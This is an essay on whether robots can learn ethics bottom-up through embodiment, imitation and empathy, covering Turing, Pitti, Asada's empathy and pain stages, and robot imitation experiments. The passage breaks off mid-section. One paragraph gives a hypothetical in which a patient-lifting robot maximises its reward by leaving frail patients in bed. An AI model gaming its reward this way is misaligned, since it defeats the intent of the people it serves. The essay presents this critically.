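# Can Robots Learn Ethics from the Bottom Up, Through Imitation and Empathy?

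## What would it mean for a robot to learn ethics from the bottom up?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build computers and robots that behave in morally acceptable ways. Many researchers in the field start from principles, asking which ethical rules a machine should follow and how to write them into software. Some roboticists think this is the wrong place to start and would rather have a robot acquire its values roughly as a child does, by moving around in the world, imitating people, coming to share their feelings, and gradually forming a sense of itself as one among others.

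Suppose a hospital has two robots that lift patients out of bed. Engineers programmed the first, the rule robot, never to hurt a patient. They defined "hurt" in terms the software can check, such as a grip above a certain force or a joint bent past a certain angle. The program blocks any planned movement that would break these limits. The second robot, the learner, has no such rule. It practised for months with people who winced, stiffened or told it to stop, and it now moves in ways that rarely produce those reactions.

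Most of the time, a patient could not tell the two robots apart. But a patient with shingles may feel pain at a light touch. No limit in the rule robot's program covers this, so it lifts the patient with the permitted force, while the learner may well ease off at the first wince. However, if the hospital wants a guarantee that a robot will never grip above a certain force, only the rule robot's engineers can give one. A physiotherapy patient, who has to go through some pain to walk again, is a problem for both robots.

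### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

The usual names for these strategies come from *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer and colleagues, 2020) calls that paper's scheme the most influential in the field and uses it to sort 48 ethical machines.

In a top-down approach, designers choose ethical principles and program the machine to apply them. Wendell Wallach's *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007) gives utilitarianism, the golden rule and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as examples. This approach is attractive because the machine can use moral knowledge that people already have. Its behaviour is predictable, and, as *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) points out, it can justify its decisions by principles that people understand.

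According to Passamonti's *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), Allen, Smit and Wallach criticized rule-based systems for coping badly with real-world tasks. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), the three explain that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or no action at all. Some principles also require a machine to work out the consequences of its actions, and those consequences have no obvious end.

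In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns its values from experience instead of being given principles. Wallach describes the goal as more like "an ideal to be discovered" than a definition of right and wrong, and he includes several quite different techniques: simulated evolution, learning from rewards, and a moral education modelled on psychologists' theories of child development. If it works, the resulting skills should be integrated with the rest of the machine rather than added on top. Wallach also thought the approach slow, and was unsure what goal to set for a system that organises itself. Passamonti reports a more specific complaint from the 2005 paper, that bottom-up agents were nowhere near being able to reflect on abstract and theoretical matters, which people do rather well.

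A hybrid approach combines top-down and bottom-up methods. Allen, Smit and Wallach favoured it because each captures "different aspects of what we commonly consider a sophisticated moral sensibility" (quoted in Tolmeijer et al.). Many builders of AI systems have since moved towards hybrid approaches, according to *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026).

A system can learn ethics from the bottom up without being a robot. Delphi, a language model presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), has no body. It learned to predict moral verdicts from human judgments, 1.7 million of them according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). Its makers worked from examples because humanity has not agreed on the general principles of morality, so scientists are in no position to pick some and install them. The roboticists are also reluctant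 to install principles, but they make the much narrower proposal that the examples should reach the machine through a body and through dealings with people.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising a machine instead of programming it is older than machine ethics. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it in the paper that introduced the Turing test. He wanted a program that could pass for an adult in conversation, and he thought that sixty people writing code steadily for fifty years might just produce one. As a faster method, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped the child's mind would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He didn't expect to get the child program right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process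 to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

Turing proposed teaching his child machine partly through punishments and rewards. The machine would become less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward. He remarked that this does not presuppose any feelings in the machine. Engineers now call this kind of method reinforcement learning. The machine tries actions, receives scores, and shifts towards the actions that score well. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function, and it determines what the machine pursues.

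That last point causes a lot of trouble. Suppose the robot's reward function gives one point for each patient it moves to a chair and takes away ten for each cry of pain. Lifting someone then raises its expected score only if the chance of a cry is below one in ten, so the robot can do best by leaving the frailest patients in bed all day, which nobody intended. Passamonti cites the more general worry that it is hard to say clearly what a bottom-up system ought to optimise.

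Turing thought rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, because they carry so little information. He gave the example of a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and who would be very sore by the end if every wrong guess earned a blow. He therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels through which a teacher could give the machine orders in some language, and he was open to building in a complete system of logic from the start. He did not think the pupil needed legs or eyes, and cited Helen Keller as evidence that education requires only two-way communication between teacher and pupil.

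The child machine is a less purely bottom-up precedent than later admirers suggest. It learns, but it can also take instruction in words and obey commands on a teacher's authority, so its design looks fairly hybrid. Its purpose was intelligence, and others extended the idea to morals.

### A body and other people

Cognitive developmental robotics is the field that most closely models robot learning on child development. Its researchers build robots that develop abilities through having a body and interacting socially, partly to test theories of how children develop. Lungarella and Gomez describe the broader area, developmental robotics, as trying to get abilities to emerge from physical and social interaction, whereas ordinary robotics would program the machine for a specific task.

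The core idea of *Cognitive Developmental Robotics* (Asada, Hosoda and colleagues, 2009) is the body, which Turing thought dispensable. They argue that a body limits what an agent can do to its surroundings and what it can sense of them, and that these limits give some order to the information it learns from. When an infant waves a hand, the sight of the movement and the feeling in the muscles always arrive together. Nothing else in the room behaves like that, so the infant can learn which parts of the world are itself.

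*Cognitive Developmental Robotics Approach*, a page on Asada's project from the Japanese funding agency JST, attributes early development mainly to the physical environment, where the infant learns about its own body and learns that objects still exist when out of sight. Joint attention (looking at what someone else is looking at), imitation, empathy and speech emerge later through interaction with other people, who support the child's efforts until it can manage alone.

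Researchers turn a hypothesis from neuroscience or psychology into a computational model. They simulate what they cannot build, such as a growing body, then test the model on robots, animals or people, revise, and repeat. If a robot develops an ability this way, the proposed mechanism can produce that ability. Finding out whether children use the same mechanism requires evidence from children.

Minoru Asada then extended the programme to feelings. Designers had already built robots that act empathically in particular situations, but Asada found these attempts limited. In *Towards Artificial Empathy* (2014), he argued that a robot's empathy should develop in stages, as natural empathy does, starting with simply catching another's emotion.

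### Pitti's claim

Alexandre Pitti, a roboticist at the ETIS laboratory in Cergy-Pontoise, France, makes the most ambitious statement about ethics, drawing on Asada and a good deal of neuroscience. In *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics in Robots*, Pitti (2018) argues that engineers "should not code directly any abstract rules", including ethical ones, into a robot's memory. He also argues that what we might think of as high-level abstract rules "can be learned and created at a very low-level" by robots that imitate and whose architecture uses predictive coding.

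An imitating robot learns to do something by observing another do it. It might just copy a movement, or it might pick up what the other person was trying to achieve. The "low level" is the level of sensing and moving, rather than symbols and sentences. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and learns from the errors. A robot that worked this way would predict what it is about to see and feel when it reaches for a cup, compare that with what it does see and feel, and adjust.

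Pitti argues that an agent gets all its knowledge through its body, so information has meaning for it only in terms of what it can sense and do. He adds that dealings with people are open-ended, so every situation is potentially new and a fixed list of rules will not cover them all. His argument also draws on infants, who seem to understand other people by treating them as "like me". The brain circuits that predict an agent's own bodily states may also predict what goes on in others. A robot with similar machinery could therefore learn about itself and others together, and its ethics would grow out of that learning as part of its behaviour. Pitti explicitly rejects adding ethics as a separate module.

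Pitti cites Turing in support, crediting him with the view that a robot should learn through trial and error and by imitation. Turing's section on learning machines includes rewards and punishments, but Pitti added imitation and the ban on coded rules.

The paper argues for these ideas but reports no experiment. Pitti uses the word "suggest" for his positive claim and calls the cognitive architectures he builds on "still speculative". He also acknowledges that a robot that learns by testing hypotheses has to be free to act and will sometimes fail. In a hospital, some patients will get hurt while the robot learns, unless it can do its early practice somewhere safer.

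The larger problem is that the argument does not fully support its conclusion. Even if a robot can learn from its own experience to predict accurately that a hard grip will hurt, that prediction is not a rule against causing pain, and a torturer would find it just as useful. The robot also needs some way to turn the prediction into a reason to hold back, and then to turn many cases of holding back into a general rule. Pitti states the end result without describing these steps, which lead to abstract reflection, the ability that Allen, Smit and Wallach found missing in bottom-up systems.

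### The kinds of empathy

Empathy is usually proposed as the way for a robot to get from prediction to restraint. But the word covers several things, and researchers disagree on where to draw the lines between them. A nurse, for example, could empathize in more than one sense with a patient who is frightened before an operation.

Emotional contagion is catching another person's emotion automatically, without knowing whose it is or what caused it, as when the nurse becomes tense just from being in the room. In affective empathy, which some papers call emotional empathy, the nurse feels something like the patient's fear and knows that it began with the patient. This requires the self-other distinction, the ability to tell one's own actions and states from those of others. Cognitive empathy is working out what the patient feels or thinks, which a nurse can do while staying calm. *Empathy Detection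 from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023) describes affective empathy as "I feel what you feel" and cognitive empathy as "I understand what you feel". Sympathy is concern for the patient, which the nurse can feel without sharing the fear.

Some definitions are broader. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a review of empathy in robots, defines affective empathy as the automatic and unconscious matching of another's emotion, which includes what the stricter usage calls contagion. The difference matters when judging claims that a robot is empathic. A machine that frowns whenever it detects a frown might count as showing affective empathy under the broader definition, but it shows contagion at most under the stricter one, since it may not attribute the frown to anybody.

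### Four tests

"Learning ethics" is just as loose a phrase. It can mean at least four things, and each of them gives a test to put to a robot. These are the four tests from here on:

- Behaviour: does the robot behave well?
- Motive: does it have a motive for behaving well that carries over to new situations?
- General rule: does it hold a rule that covers cases unlike the ones it learned from?
- Reasons: can it give reasons for the rule, and revise the rule when the reasons turn out to be bad?

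The patient cares about how the robot behaves, and behaviour is the easiest of the four to check. It was also the focus of Allen and colleagues in 2005, who said they wanted machines that act as if they were moral agents. In the Moral Turing Test they describe, a judge reads pairs of descriptions of what a human and a machine did, and the machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. Both hospital robots could pass this test on an ordinary morning. Allen and colleagues recognised that the standard may be too low, given how people behave.

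A test for a motive is to move the robot to a new setting, such as a kitchen with a toddler underfoot. A robot that counts other people's pain against any action that causes it will keep a hot pan out of the toddler's reach without further training, whereas one that has only learned to lift without causing winces will have nothing to guide it. "Motive" here means only whatever steers the robot's choices, whether or not it feels anything. Watching the robot work will not quickly show whether it has such a motive. Tolmeijer and colleagues make a similar point about virtue, which nobody can establish from a series of good actions without knowing what produced them.

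The physiotherapy patient shows why a general rule goes beyond a motive against causing pain. A robot with a strong motive of that kind would stop the exercises, and the patient would not walk again. The robot needs to distinguish pain from harm, and to have a rule about harm that applies even when one occurs without the other. Allen and colleagues contrast specific constraints such as "obey posted speed limits" with abstract ones such as "never cause harm to a human being". Only the abstract kind is much use here, and that kind is hard to learn from examples of people wincing.

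Responding to reasons is harder still. Suppose a robot has learned from patients' real reactions to be gentlest with those who complain loudest and rough with the stoical ones. To respond to reasons, it would have to recognise on reflection that loudness is a poor reason for better treatment, and change. The psychologists Paxton and Greene, whom Passamonti quotes, define moral reasoning in this way, as consciously checking a moral judgment for consistency with one's other moral commitments. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make a related distinction between two senses of "values", what people happen to prefer and ethical principles that one can reasonably defend. A robot that learns from the people around it will pick up their preferences, whether or not those preferences are defensible.

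A learner can pass one of these tests and fail another. The rule robot has a rule of sorts with no motive behind it, while a kind three-year-old has a motive but few reasons. Pitti's positive claim is about general rules, but most of his support for it, imitation and the prediction of other people's states, bears on behaviour and perhaps on motive.

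## What is Asada's developmental scenario?

Asada works out some of the steps that Pitti leaves out. In his scenario, a robot starts out unable to tell itself from others, then acquires, in a particular order, the abilities that turn distress caught from others into concern for them. Asada presented the main version in *Towards Artificial Empathy*, which appeared online in 2014 and in print in 2015. In 2019 he added a hypothesis about how pain could lead such a robot to develop morality.

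WE-4RII, a humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo, was one of the existing robots that Asada found limited. It could produce rich facial expressions and gestures, and people who watched it responded emotionally. But its designers had specified almost everything it did, which left it little room to learn to share feelings with people.

### Mimicry and contagion

Asada's scenario takes its outline from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who compared empathy to a Russian doll. The innermost doll is perception-action matching, a simple mechanism that activates an animal's own machinery for doing or feeling something when it perceives another doing or feeling the same. The larger dolls are later and more demanding abilities, such as taking another's perspective, and each still contains the smaller ones. De Waal used the same doll to describe imitation and empathy in parallel. Imitation starts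 from motor mimicry, the automatic copying of a movement, and empathy starts from emotional contagion.

As a possible example of contagion, Asada cites an experiment in which one mouse watched another receive an electric shock accompanied by a tone. Eventually the observer froze at the tone, although it had never been shocked. The observer need not have understood anything about the other mouse, or even registered that the fear came from it.

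Asada connects empathy with mimicry by citing the chameleon effect, people's tendency to unconsciously copy the behaviour of whoever they are dealing with. More empathic people show this tendency more strongly. He suggests that copying someone's behaviour also produces the feeling that goes with it. A robot that worked this way would copy a frown, and because its own frowns are linked to a certain internal state, copying the frown would put it in that state. The stronger mimicry in empathic people fits this idea, but it would also be expected if they paid more attention to others.

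Asada arranges these abilities along a slope, from the unconscious and bodily at the bottom to the conscious and mental at the top. Each ability includes those below it. He takes this to be the order in which evolution produced them. He thinks children acquire them in the same order if "ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny", meaning that an individual's development repeats the history of its species. Biologists gave that up as a general law long ago. It may still hold for empathy, but only evidence from children could show this, and Asada asks for more brain-imaging studies of them.

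### Three stages of the self

Affective empathy requires the self-other distinction, so much of this scenario depends on how the robot develops a self. Asada describes three stages of this development, partly following the psychologist Ulric Neisser, and explains all of them by synchronisation, the process by which one rhythm comes to match another.

An infant first synchronises with objects. It beats on the table, knocks and reaches, and adjusts its movements to the feedback it gets. When two rhythms have the same period, their phase difference measures how far one lags behind the other, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. At zero, the infant and the object move exactly together. Asada thinks oscillating neural activity is a strong candidate for the mechanism behind this synchronisation. The infant develops what Neisser called an ecological self, roughly a sense of oneself as a body acting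 on its surroundings. A caregiver may help throughout, but the infant does not represent her as a separate person.

The interpersonal self develops as the infant synchronises with the caregiver. At first the infant takes her actions for its own, partly because its senses and muscles are too immature to separate the two. She makes synchronising easier by adapting her speech and movements to the infant. Later she helps less, so the infant has to control its own actions, and it gradually comes to treat hers as different. The two begin to take turns, throwing a ball back and forth or calling and answering. Their actions are now 180 degrees (half a cycle) out of phase, so one acts while the other waits. Waiting is a new skill for the infant, which has to detect where it is in the exchange and hold back a movement it could make. Asada supposes that the mirror neuron system (brain areas active both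 when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action) supports this development internally, alongside the caregiver's external support.

A child with a social self can choose whose rhythm to match. If its playmate leaves, or someone else attracts its attention, it switches to another person's rhythm. It can also swap roles, such as from throwing to catching, and play make-believe, using a pretend phone or eating imaginary food.

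A robot would need a mechanism for each stage. It has to synchronise with an outside rhythm, then inhibit its own actions so that it can take turns, and then switch between partners, real or imaginary. Asada expects inhibition and switching to emerge from the earlier stages, and does not want designers to add them as separate parts. This is probably the least developed part of the scenario, because he doesn't explain what would make them emerge, and a robot that synchronises well might go a long time without starting to take turns.

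### Seven points on the way to a group

Asada then lines up the development of empathy with the development of the self and marks seven points along the way. He numbered and described them in 2015 and listed their names in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (2019). His diagram shows each emotional state as a circle with an arrow whose direction represents the emotion. Up to the fourth point, the robot's arrow and the other person's arrow face the same way.

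Suppose a robot in a nursery sees a two-year-old trip, land on one knee and start to cry.

1. No discrimination between self and others. The crying puts the robot in a state of distress. Nothing marks the distress as the robot's or as the child's. This is emotional contagion.
2. Discrimination between self and non-self. The robot can tell its own body from the rest of the nursery. It still catches the distress, and the child is so far just part of the surroundings.
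3. Self-awareness. The robot registers the distress as a state that it is in, and can begin to connect it with the child's. This is the start of affective empathy.
4. Complete discrimination between self and others. The robot represents the child's state separately from its own and can consider the fall from her side. If she is crying about a biscuit that rolled under the cupboard, and her knee is fine, the robot can work that out. This is cognitive empathy.
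5. Metacognition of the self as another. The robot understands that the child is distressed but is no longer distressed in the same way. It is concerned for her, which is sympathy or compassion.
6. Emotion regulation of the self as another. The robot can divide its own emotional life in two and observe one part from the other. If the children later act out the fall as a game, it can perceive the scene as sad and still enjoy playing.
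7. Control of emotion by in-group and out-group. The robot has learned that some children are on its side. It shares the distress of a child from its own group, and may be pleased if the one who fell belongs to a rival group.

The general order of the scenario is clearer than its numbering, because the names and descriptions do not fit together perfectly. In 2015 Asada introduced metacognition, or thinking about one's own thoughts or feelings, as an extension of sympathy, but the 2019 name places it where sympathy first appears. In another passage of the 2015 paper, the robot stops matching the other's emotion as early as the move from self-awareness to complete discrimination. Asada also assigns the first four points jointly to contagion, affective empathy and cognitive empathy, so the exact boundaries in the nursery example are an interpretation.

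Asada writes most about how a robot might learn to take another's perspective. Children understand by 24 months, but not at 18, that someone else may see different things from what they see. Engineers would conventionally have the robot reconstruct the room in three dimensions and calculate the view from where the other person is standing. That requires precise knowledge of focal lengths, visual angles and the robot's own limbs, and Asada finds it unrealistic that toddlers estimate such things between 18 and 24 months.

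Asada would rather have the robot learn from shared goals. A caregiver helps it reach for a toy, sometimes from behind it, beside it or face to face. Because the goal is the same each time, the robot can learn to group these views as one action. The robot could also learn a value for each situation based on how close it is to the goal, and then recognise what another person is doing from how the value changes. This seems a plausible way to learn what someone can see and is trying to get, but working out how that person feels, for example about a lost biscuit, requires more.

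Some of Asada's own evidence also fits awkwardly with a single line of development. In a study he cites by Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had trouble with cognitive empathy, while those with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus had trouble with affective empathy. If each ability can fail while the other survives, cognitive empathy is not simply an extra layer built on affective empathy.

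Asada accepts that the two seem to be separate systems, and thinks that how they relate matters more than which comes first. The psychologist Adam Smith suggested that they are separable but complementary, and Asada sees this as a way for designers to control a robot's sensitivity to others' feelings and its ability to work out what those feelings are. A designer could then turn the sensitivity down and leave the ability high. The robot would know how the child felt but remain unmoved, a combination that Smith associated with antisocial personality disorder.

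### Why matching has to stop

Each step before sympathy makes the robot better at sharing what someone else feels. Sympathy requires the robot to stop sharing the feeling, because a robot that fully matches the distress of the child on the nursery floor is no better able to deal with her fall than she is.

In *Why Not Artificial Sympathy?*, Asada, Nagai and Ishihara (2012) observed that doctors can infer their patients' distress and operate to relieve it, but often find it hard to operate on their own sons or daughters. They called the doctor's detached inference "empathy" and the parent's direct sharing "sympathy", and they saw direct sharing as the real challenge for robotics. By 2015 Asada had decided that these definitions were imprecise and apparently lacked support from neuroscience. He almost reversed them, putting the sharing under empathy and describing sympathy as a response in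 which the emotions differ. The example of the doctor supports the change, since a parent too upset to operate shows what happens when someone matches a feeling and can't regulate it.

In the 2015 model, the robot first perceives the child's distress and understands its cause. It then inhibits its own matching response and switches to a different state, such as concern. It can only do this if it already represents her state separately from its own. If the robot had a single distress signal for both of them, suppressing it would also remove the information that she is hurt. This is a good reason for putting sympathy after the self-other distinction. Asada distinguishes slightly between sympathy, which leans more on affective empathy, and compassion, which leans more on cognitive empathy, but he gives the difference little weight.

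The inhibition is supposed to be the kind that the infant learned by taking turns, but the analogy is loose. Two people who take turns with a ball keep the same rhythm and differ only in timing, whereas a nurse who feels concern for a frightened patient differs from the patient in what she feels. Asada uses "synchronize" for both. A robot that has learned to wait for a ball can hold back a movement, but it would take further evidence to show that this helps it hold back a feeling. Asada says only that the two developments "could parallel" each other.

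Once a robot can feel something different from what the other person feels, Asada extends this ability in two directions, inward and outward. The inward extension is the divided self, which he illustrates with sad music. Listeners perceive the music as sad yet find it pleasant, and he explains this as an "objective" self perceiving the sadness while a "subjective" self feels the pleasure.

The outward extension produces envy, which is displeasure at someone else's good fortune, and schadenfreude, which is pleasure at someone's misfortune. Both begin with the same matching as empathy: the robot picks up the fallen child's distress, but the social situation then evokes the opposite feeling. Asada treats a group as an enlarged self whose members synchronize with one another but not with outsiders. Hostility may follow if groups compete. He thinks envy and schadenfreude require more control than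 sympathy does, and he cites the view that they evolved because early hunter-gatherers needed to hold their groups together.

So the most developed robot in the model can enjoy seeing a child from the wrong group fall over. Asada was describing how human feelings develop, and they include this one. But a robot could therefore go through the whole sequence without becoming any kinder. Whether it feels concern or glee depends on whom it counts as part of its group, which it would presumably learn from the people who raise it. They might teach it to include everybody, but the 2015 model has no step at which the robot could discover that a child's pain matters whichever group she belongs to. A general moral rule would have to contain something like that.

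### From pain to proto-morality

The 2015 paper is about empathy. Asada turned to morality by way of pain, which had been on his mind for some time. Asada and colleagues had ended their 2012 paper with the challenge of giving a robot a concept of pain, by which they meant grasping what pain means as well as receiving a signal from a sensor. In 2019 he made pain the starting point of a working hypothesis with five steps:

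1. Engineers build a pain nervous system into a robot, so that it can feel pain.
2. The robot develops a mirror neuron system, through which it may feel pain in others.
3. It develops emotional contagion, affective empathy, cognitive empathy, and sympathy or compassion.
4. Proto-morality emerges.
5. The robot could be a moral being, and at the same time something to which others owe moral consideration.

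The step before proto-morality covers the whole development of empathy that Asada described in 2015. He does not define proto-morality, but his 2019 article describes how a robot might come to help someone. If the nursery robot knocks its knee, its sensors transmit the pain's location, strength and type. The robot also records the cause if the experience is new, or strengthens the existing memory if it has happened before. It learns what brings relief, such as rubbing the sore place. When it later sees the child fall, it shares her pain, recalls its own similar experience, and acts to reduce her pain.

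Asada thinks a robot that managed this could be a moral agent. He adds that such agency could be a solution to Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. That seems too hopeful. The law is about harm, but the robot has learned to reduce pain, so it would still stop the physiotherapy patient's exercises. It also uses its own injuries as a guide to other people's. This may work for a bumped knee, but a robot that has never felt pain at a light touch has no similar experience to recall when it lifts the patient with shingles. Asada's robot would behave well in familiar cases, perhaps with a motive, so "proto" is a fair word for what he describes.

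Asada reasons that a robot that treats others morally may have a right to moral treatment in return. But newborn babies don't have to behave well to deserve moral consideration, and one common reason for giving it to them is that they can suffer. By that reasoning, a robot that really felt pain would deserve consideration from the moment its pain system was switched on, before it had comforted anyone. If the system only steers the robot away from damage, without the robot feeling pain, it is not obvious why learning to comfort children should entitle it to moral consideration.

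An earlier version of Asada's hypothesis, in *Artificial Pain*, has a sixth step, a legal system for robots and AI. In both versions, Asada asks whether people could hold such a robot responsible for an accident, and if so how.

### How much of this exists

Asada acknowledged in 2015 that a computational model of the whole process "does not yet exist". His group and other researchers had modelled parts of it, for example with a robot that learns to connect a caregiver's facial expressions with its own internal states. Some of these projects did not directly concern emotion, and Asada placed them in the scenario afterwards. He also warned that the brain studies behind his proposed neural structure had used different tasks and measures, so their findings might be inconsistent.

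Asada deliberately left language out of his scenario. Some patients with severe aphasia, who have largely lost the use of language, can still work out what other people think. Asada concluded that this ability does not require language, and that empathy probably doesn't either. The argument is reasonable for empathy, but these patients had language before they lost it, so they are weaker evidence about how the ability develops. The omission matters more for ethics, because people pass on rules, and the reasons for them, largely in words. Even Turing's child machine was meant to take instruction in some language. Without language, if the nursery robot laughed at a child from the rival group, nobody could explain to it why it shouldn't.

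Motivation is another gap. Most of the robots and models that Asada reviewed in 2015 had no emotional states arising from anything like internal organs. He thought that a robot would need some form of homeostasis, which keeps internal states such as energy within the range the body needs. But homeostasis alone gives a robot little reason to act when nothing disturbs it. WAMOEBA, an earlier robot from Waseda University, adapted to outside stimuli to keep its internal state stable, and when there were none, its best option was to sleep. Asada therefore wanted to add intrinsic motivation, a drive to do things for their own sake. He called its emergence a key issue and noted that researchers had not yet studied its relationship with empathy intensively. Without an account of motivation, it is hard to explain why a robot that understood the child's distress would act on it.

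Asada was even franker in the 2019 article, where he wrote that he had a conceptual model of how empathy develops, but that the generation of moral behaviour was for now "a story of fantasy". He listed three technical problems to solve first: connecting pain sensing with an emotional and motivational response, recalling the relevant experience when seeing someone else in pain, and producing behaviour that reduces the pain. These cover nearly every step from feeling pain to helping someone else. For the pain system, his group had built a soft touch sensor that could distinguish rubbing from hammering.

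*Robot pain is a key component for the artificial conscious mind* (Asada, 2023), the abstract of a talk at the University of Maryland, repeats the hypothesis more tentatively. Asada still states that a pain system is to be built into a robot, but no longer adds that the robot will feel pain. He now only asks whether the robot can use the system to understand pain in others, whether empathy and proto-morality can emerge, and whether the robot could be a moral being. He notes that the points are numbered in order of his confidence, presumably from most to least.

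That ordering makes sense because each step depends on the ones before it. If each of the first four steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, assuming the previous ones had succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be only about 41 per cent. Asada himself gave no figures. He has kept working on the subject, and *Toward Socially Aware Robots* (Asada and Kawai, 2026) discusses pain together with embodiment and governance.

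## Can a robot learn through imitation that others are like itself?

In Asada's scenario, the robot sees a frown, copies it, and comes to share the feeling that goes with it. Even the copying is hard, because the robot senses its own frown as motor positions and the other person's as a pattern of light. These signals have nothing obvious in common, so the robot has to learn which seen movement matches which felt one. Researchers call this the correspondence problem, and according to *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* (2022), they still disagree about how people solve it.

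The problem is easier for some parts of the body than others. An infant can watch its own hand wave and compare it with someone else's, although the other hand is bigger, appears from a different angle and moves at a different time. But an infant cannot see its own face, so to copy someone sticking out their tongue, it has to match the sight of their tongue to the feeling of moving its own.

### "Like me"

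The developmental psychologist Andrew Meltzoff holds that infants understand other people as "like me". On his account, an infant recognises other people's actions as ones it can do itself. It also knows from experience the mental states that go with its own actions, such as wanting a toy when it reaches for one. So when someone else reaches for a toy, the infant can understand that the person wants it. Pitti proposes giving robots the same ability, so they can understand human intentions through their own bodies.

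This inference can go wrong when similar behaviour has different causes. A robot that stiffens only when a joint nears its limit would wrongly infer that a patient who stiffens out of fear has a joint near its limit. Even this mistaken inference requires the robot to first match the patient's stiffening to its own.

A robot can find the match through predictive coding. By waving its arms for long enough, it can learn to predict the sight g(m) that follows each motor command m. The prediction error is the difference between g(m) and v, what its camera records. When the robot moves its own arm, the error is close to zero, which is good evidence that the arm belongs to it. When someone else waves, the sight doesn't match what the robot expects from its current command, so the error is large. The robot can then search its other commands for the one whose expected sight is closest to v, which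 is its own version of what the other person is doing.

Roboticists have had some success in using prediction errors to help robots recognise themselves. Pitti wrote in 2018 that no robot could even roughly recognise itself in a mirror. *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang et al., 2020) describes a model that lets Nao, a small humanoid, reach for a mark on its own face, a test children pass at around 20 months. Nao had learned to predict what its face looks like, so the mark showed up as a prediction error, and the robot reached for it using a previously learned mapping to its arm joints. The paper also describes an earlier robot that learned to predict the effects of its movements in front of a mirror, and recognised itself because the errors stayed small.

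Matching someone else's movements is harder. The robot sees another person's wave late and from a different angle, and that person's head and torso move as well. If the robot compares every detail, the wave may be no closer to its own wave than to several other gestures. It needs to ignore the details that vary with who is moving and keep those that identify the movement.

### Blurred vision

Nagai, Kawai and Asada (2011), in *Emergence of mirror neuron system*, proposed that infants learn to match other people's actions to their own because they see badly at first. To an infant with blurred vision, its own wave and its mother's look much the same, so it links both to the motor command for waving. As its sight improves, it starts to tell the two waves apart, but both stay linked to that command.

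The same group tested a refined version on M3-Neony, a humanoid built to resemble an infant, in *Perceptual Development Triggered by its Self-Organization in Cognitive Learning* (Kawai, Nagai and Asada, 2012). The robot sat facing an experimenter, and both could make the same six gestures: waving the right arm, the left arm or both, either vertically or horizontally. Each chose gestures at random, and the experimenter moved two to three seconds after the robot. The researchers recorded 120 sets of visual data and ran the learning on them afterwards.

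The robot's visual input was a set of arrows showing the speed and direction of motion in each part of the image. A program blurred the arrows across direction, space and time. The width of each blur was Z − (Z − 1)ψ, where Z is the full range and ψ is a "maturational clock" that runs from 0 to 1. For example, in a 90-frame recording, the blur over time would start 90 frames wide, covering the experimenter's entire delay, and end one frame wide.

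Learning then went as follows:

1. The program sorted the blurred sights into clusters of similar ones.
2. It strengthened the link between a cluster and a motor command whenever the robot saw the one while executing the other. This is Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Clusters that looked similar to the current sight also gained a little.
3. When the number of clusters stopped changing for a set number of steps, the clock advanced and vision became sharper.
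4. Sharper vision split some clusters, for instance into the robot's own vertical wave and the experimenter's. Each new cluster inherited the links of its closest predecessors.

The experimenter did not need to imitate the robot. The robot learned what its commands looked like mostly by watching its own arms, and it linked the experimenter's gestures to the same commands because they fell into the same clusters as its own movements. When the robot had sharp vision from the start, the experimenter's gestures formed separate clusters, and the robot linked these to whatever it was doing at the time.

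The results fit this explanation. Across twenty trials per condition, robots whose vision improved slowly at first and quickly later developed the strongest links between their commands and the experimenter's matching gestures. Steady improvement produced weaker links. A robot with sharp vision throughout learned to recognise its own gestures but formed no strong links to the experimenter's. After training with gradually improving vision, the robot watched the experimenter wave both arms, first vertically and then horizontally, and its own commands for those movements became active.

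In *The Role of Temporal Variance in Motions*, Baraglia, Nagai and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with Affetto, a child robot whose air-driven joints make the timing of its movements less regular. This time the experimenter deliberately copied the robot. The links were stronger when the timing varied more, apparently because the robot and the experimenter then moved at the same time more often.

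These experiments make a good case that poor eyesight can help a learner find the match, but the results depended heavily on two conditions. Kawai and colleagues programmed new clusters to inherit old links, so it is not surprising that the links lasted. They also gave the robot and the experimenter the same six gestures, so the robot had to work out which gestures matched but could not discover that a person might be unlike it.

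A robot with blurred vision does not think that others are like itself, because it cannot tell that there are others. It comes closer to Meltzoff's idea only later, when it can distinguish the experimenter's wave from its own and still links both to the same command. Asada acknowledges that the model concerns imitation and not empathy. He places it between the first and third of his seven points.

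### Using the caregiver as a mirror

Blurred vision does not help with faces, because a robot has to see its own movement to learn this way and it cannot see its own face. In an earlier experiment from Asada's group, a caregiver provided the view the robot lacked. Parents tend to imitate and exaggerate their babies' expressions, often without thinking about it, which psychologists call intuitive parenting. Watanabe, Ogino and Asada (2007) used this behavior in *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting* to teach a robot what facial expressions mean.

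The robot had an internal state that changed in response to stimuli. The model placed emotions in a space based on the psychologist James Russell's scheme, whose basic dimensions are pleasantness and arousal. When something put the robot into a pleasant state, it smiled. The caregiver responded with a bigger smile, so the robot saw a smile while it was in the pleasant state. It linked the sight of the smile to that state by Hebbian learning. Later, when the caregiver smiled first, the robot entered the pleasant state and smiled back.

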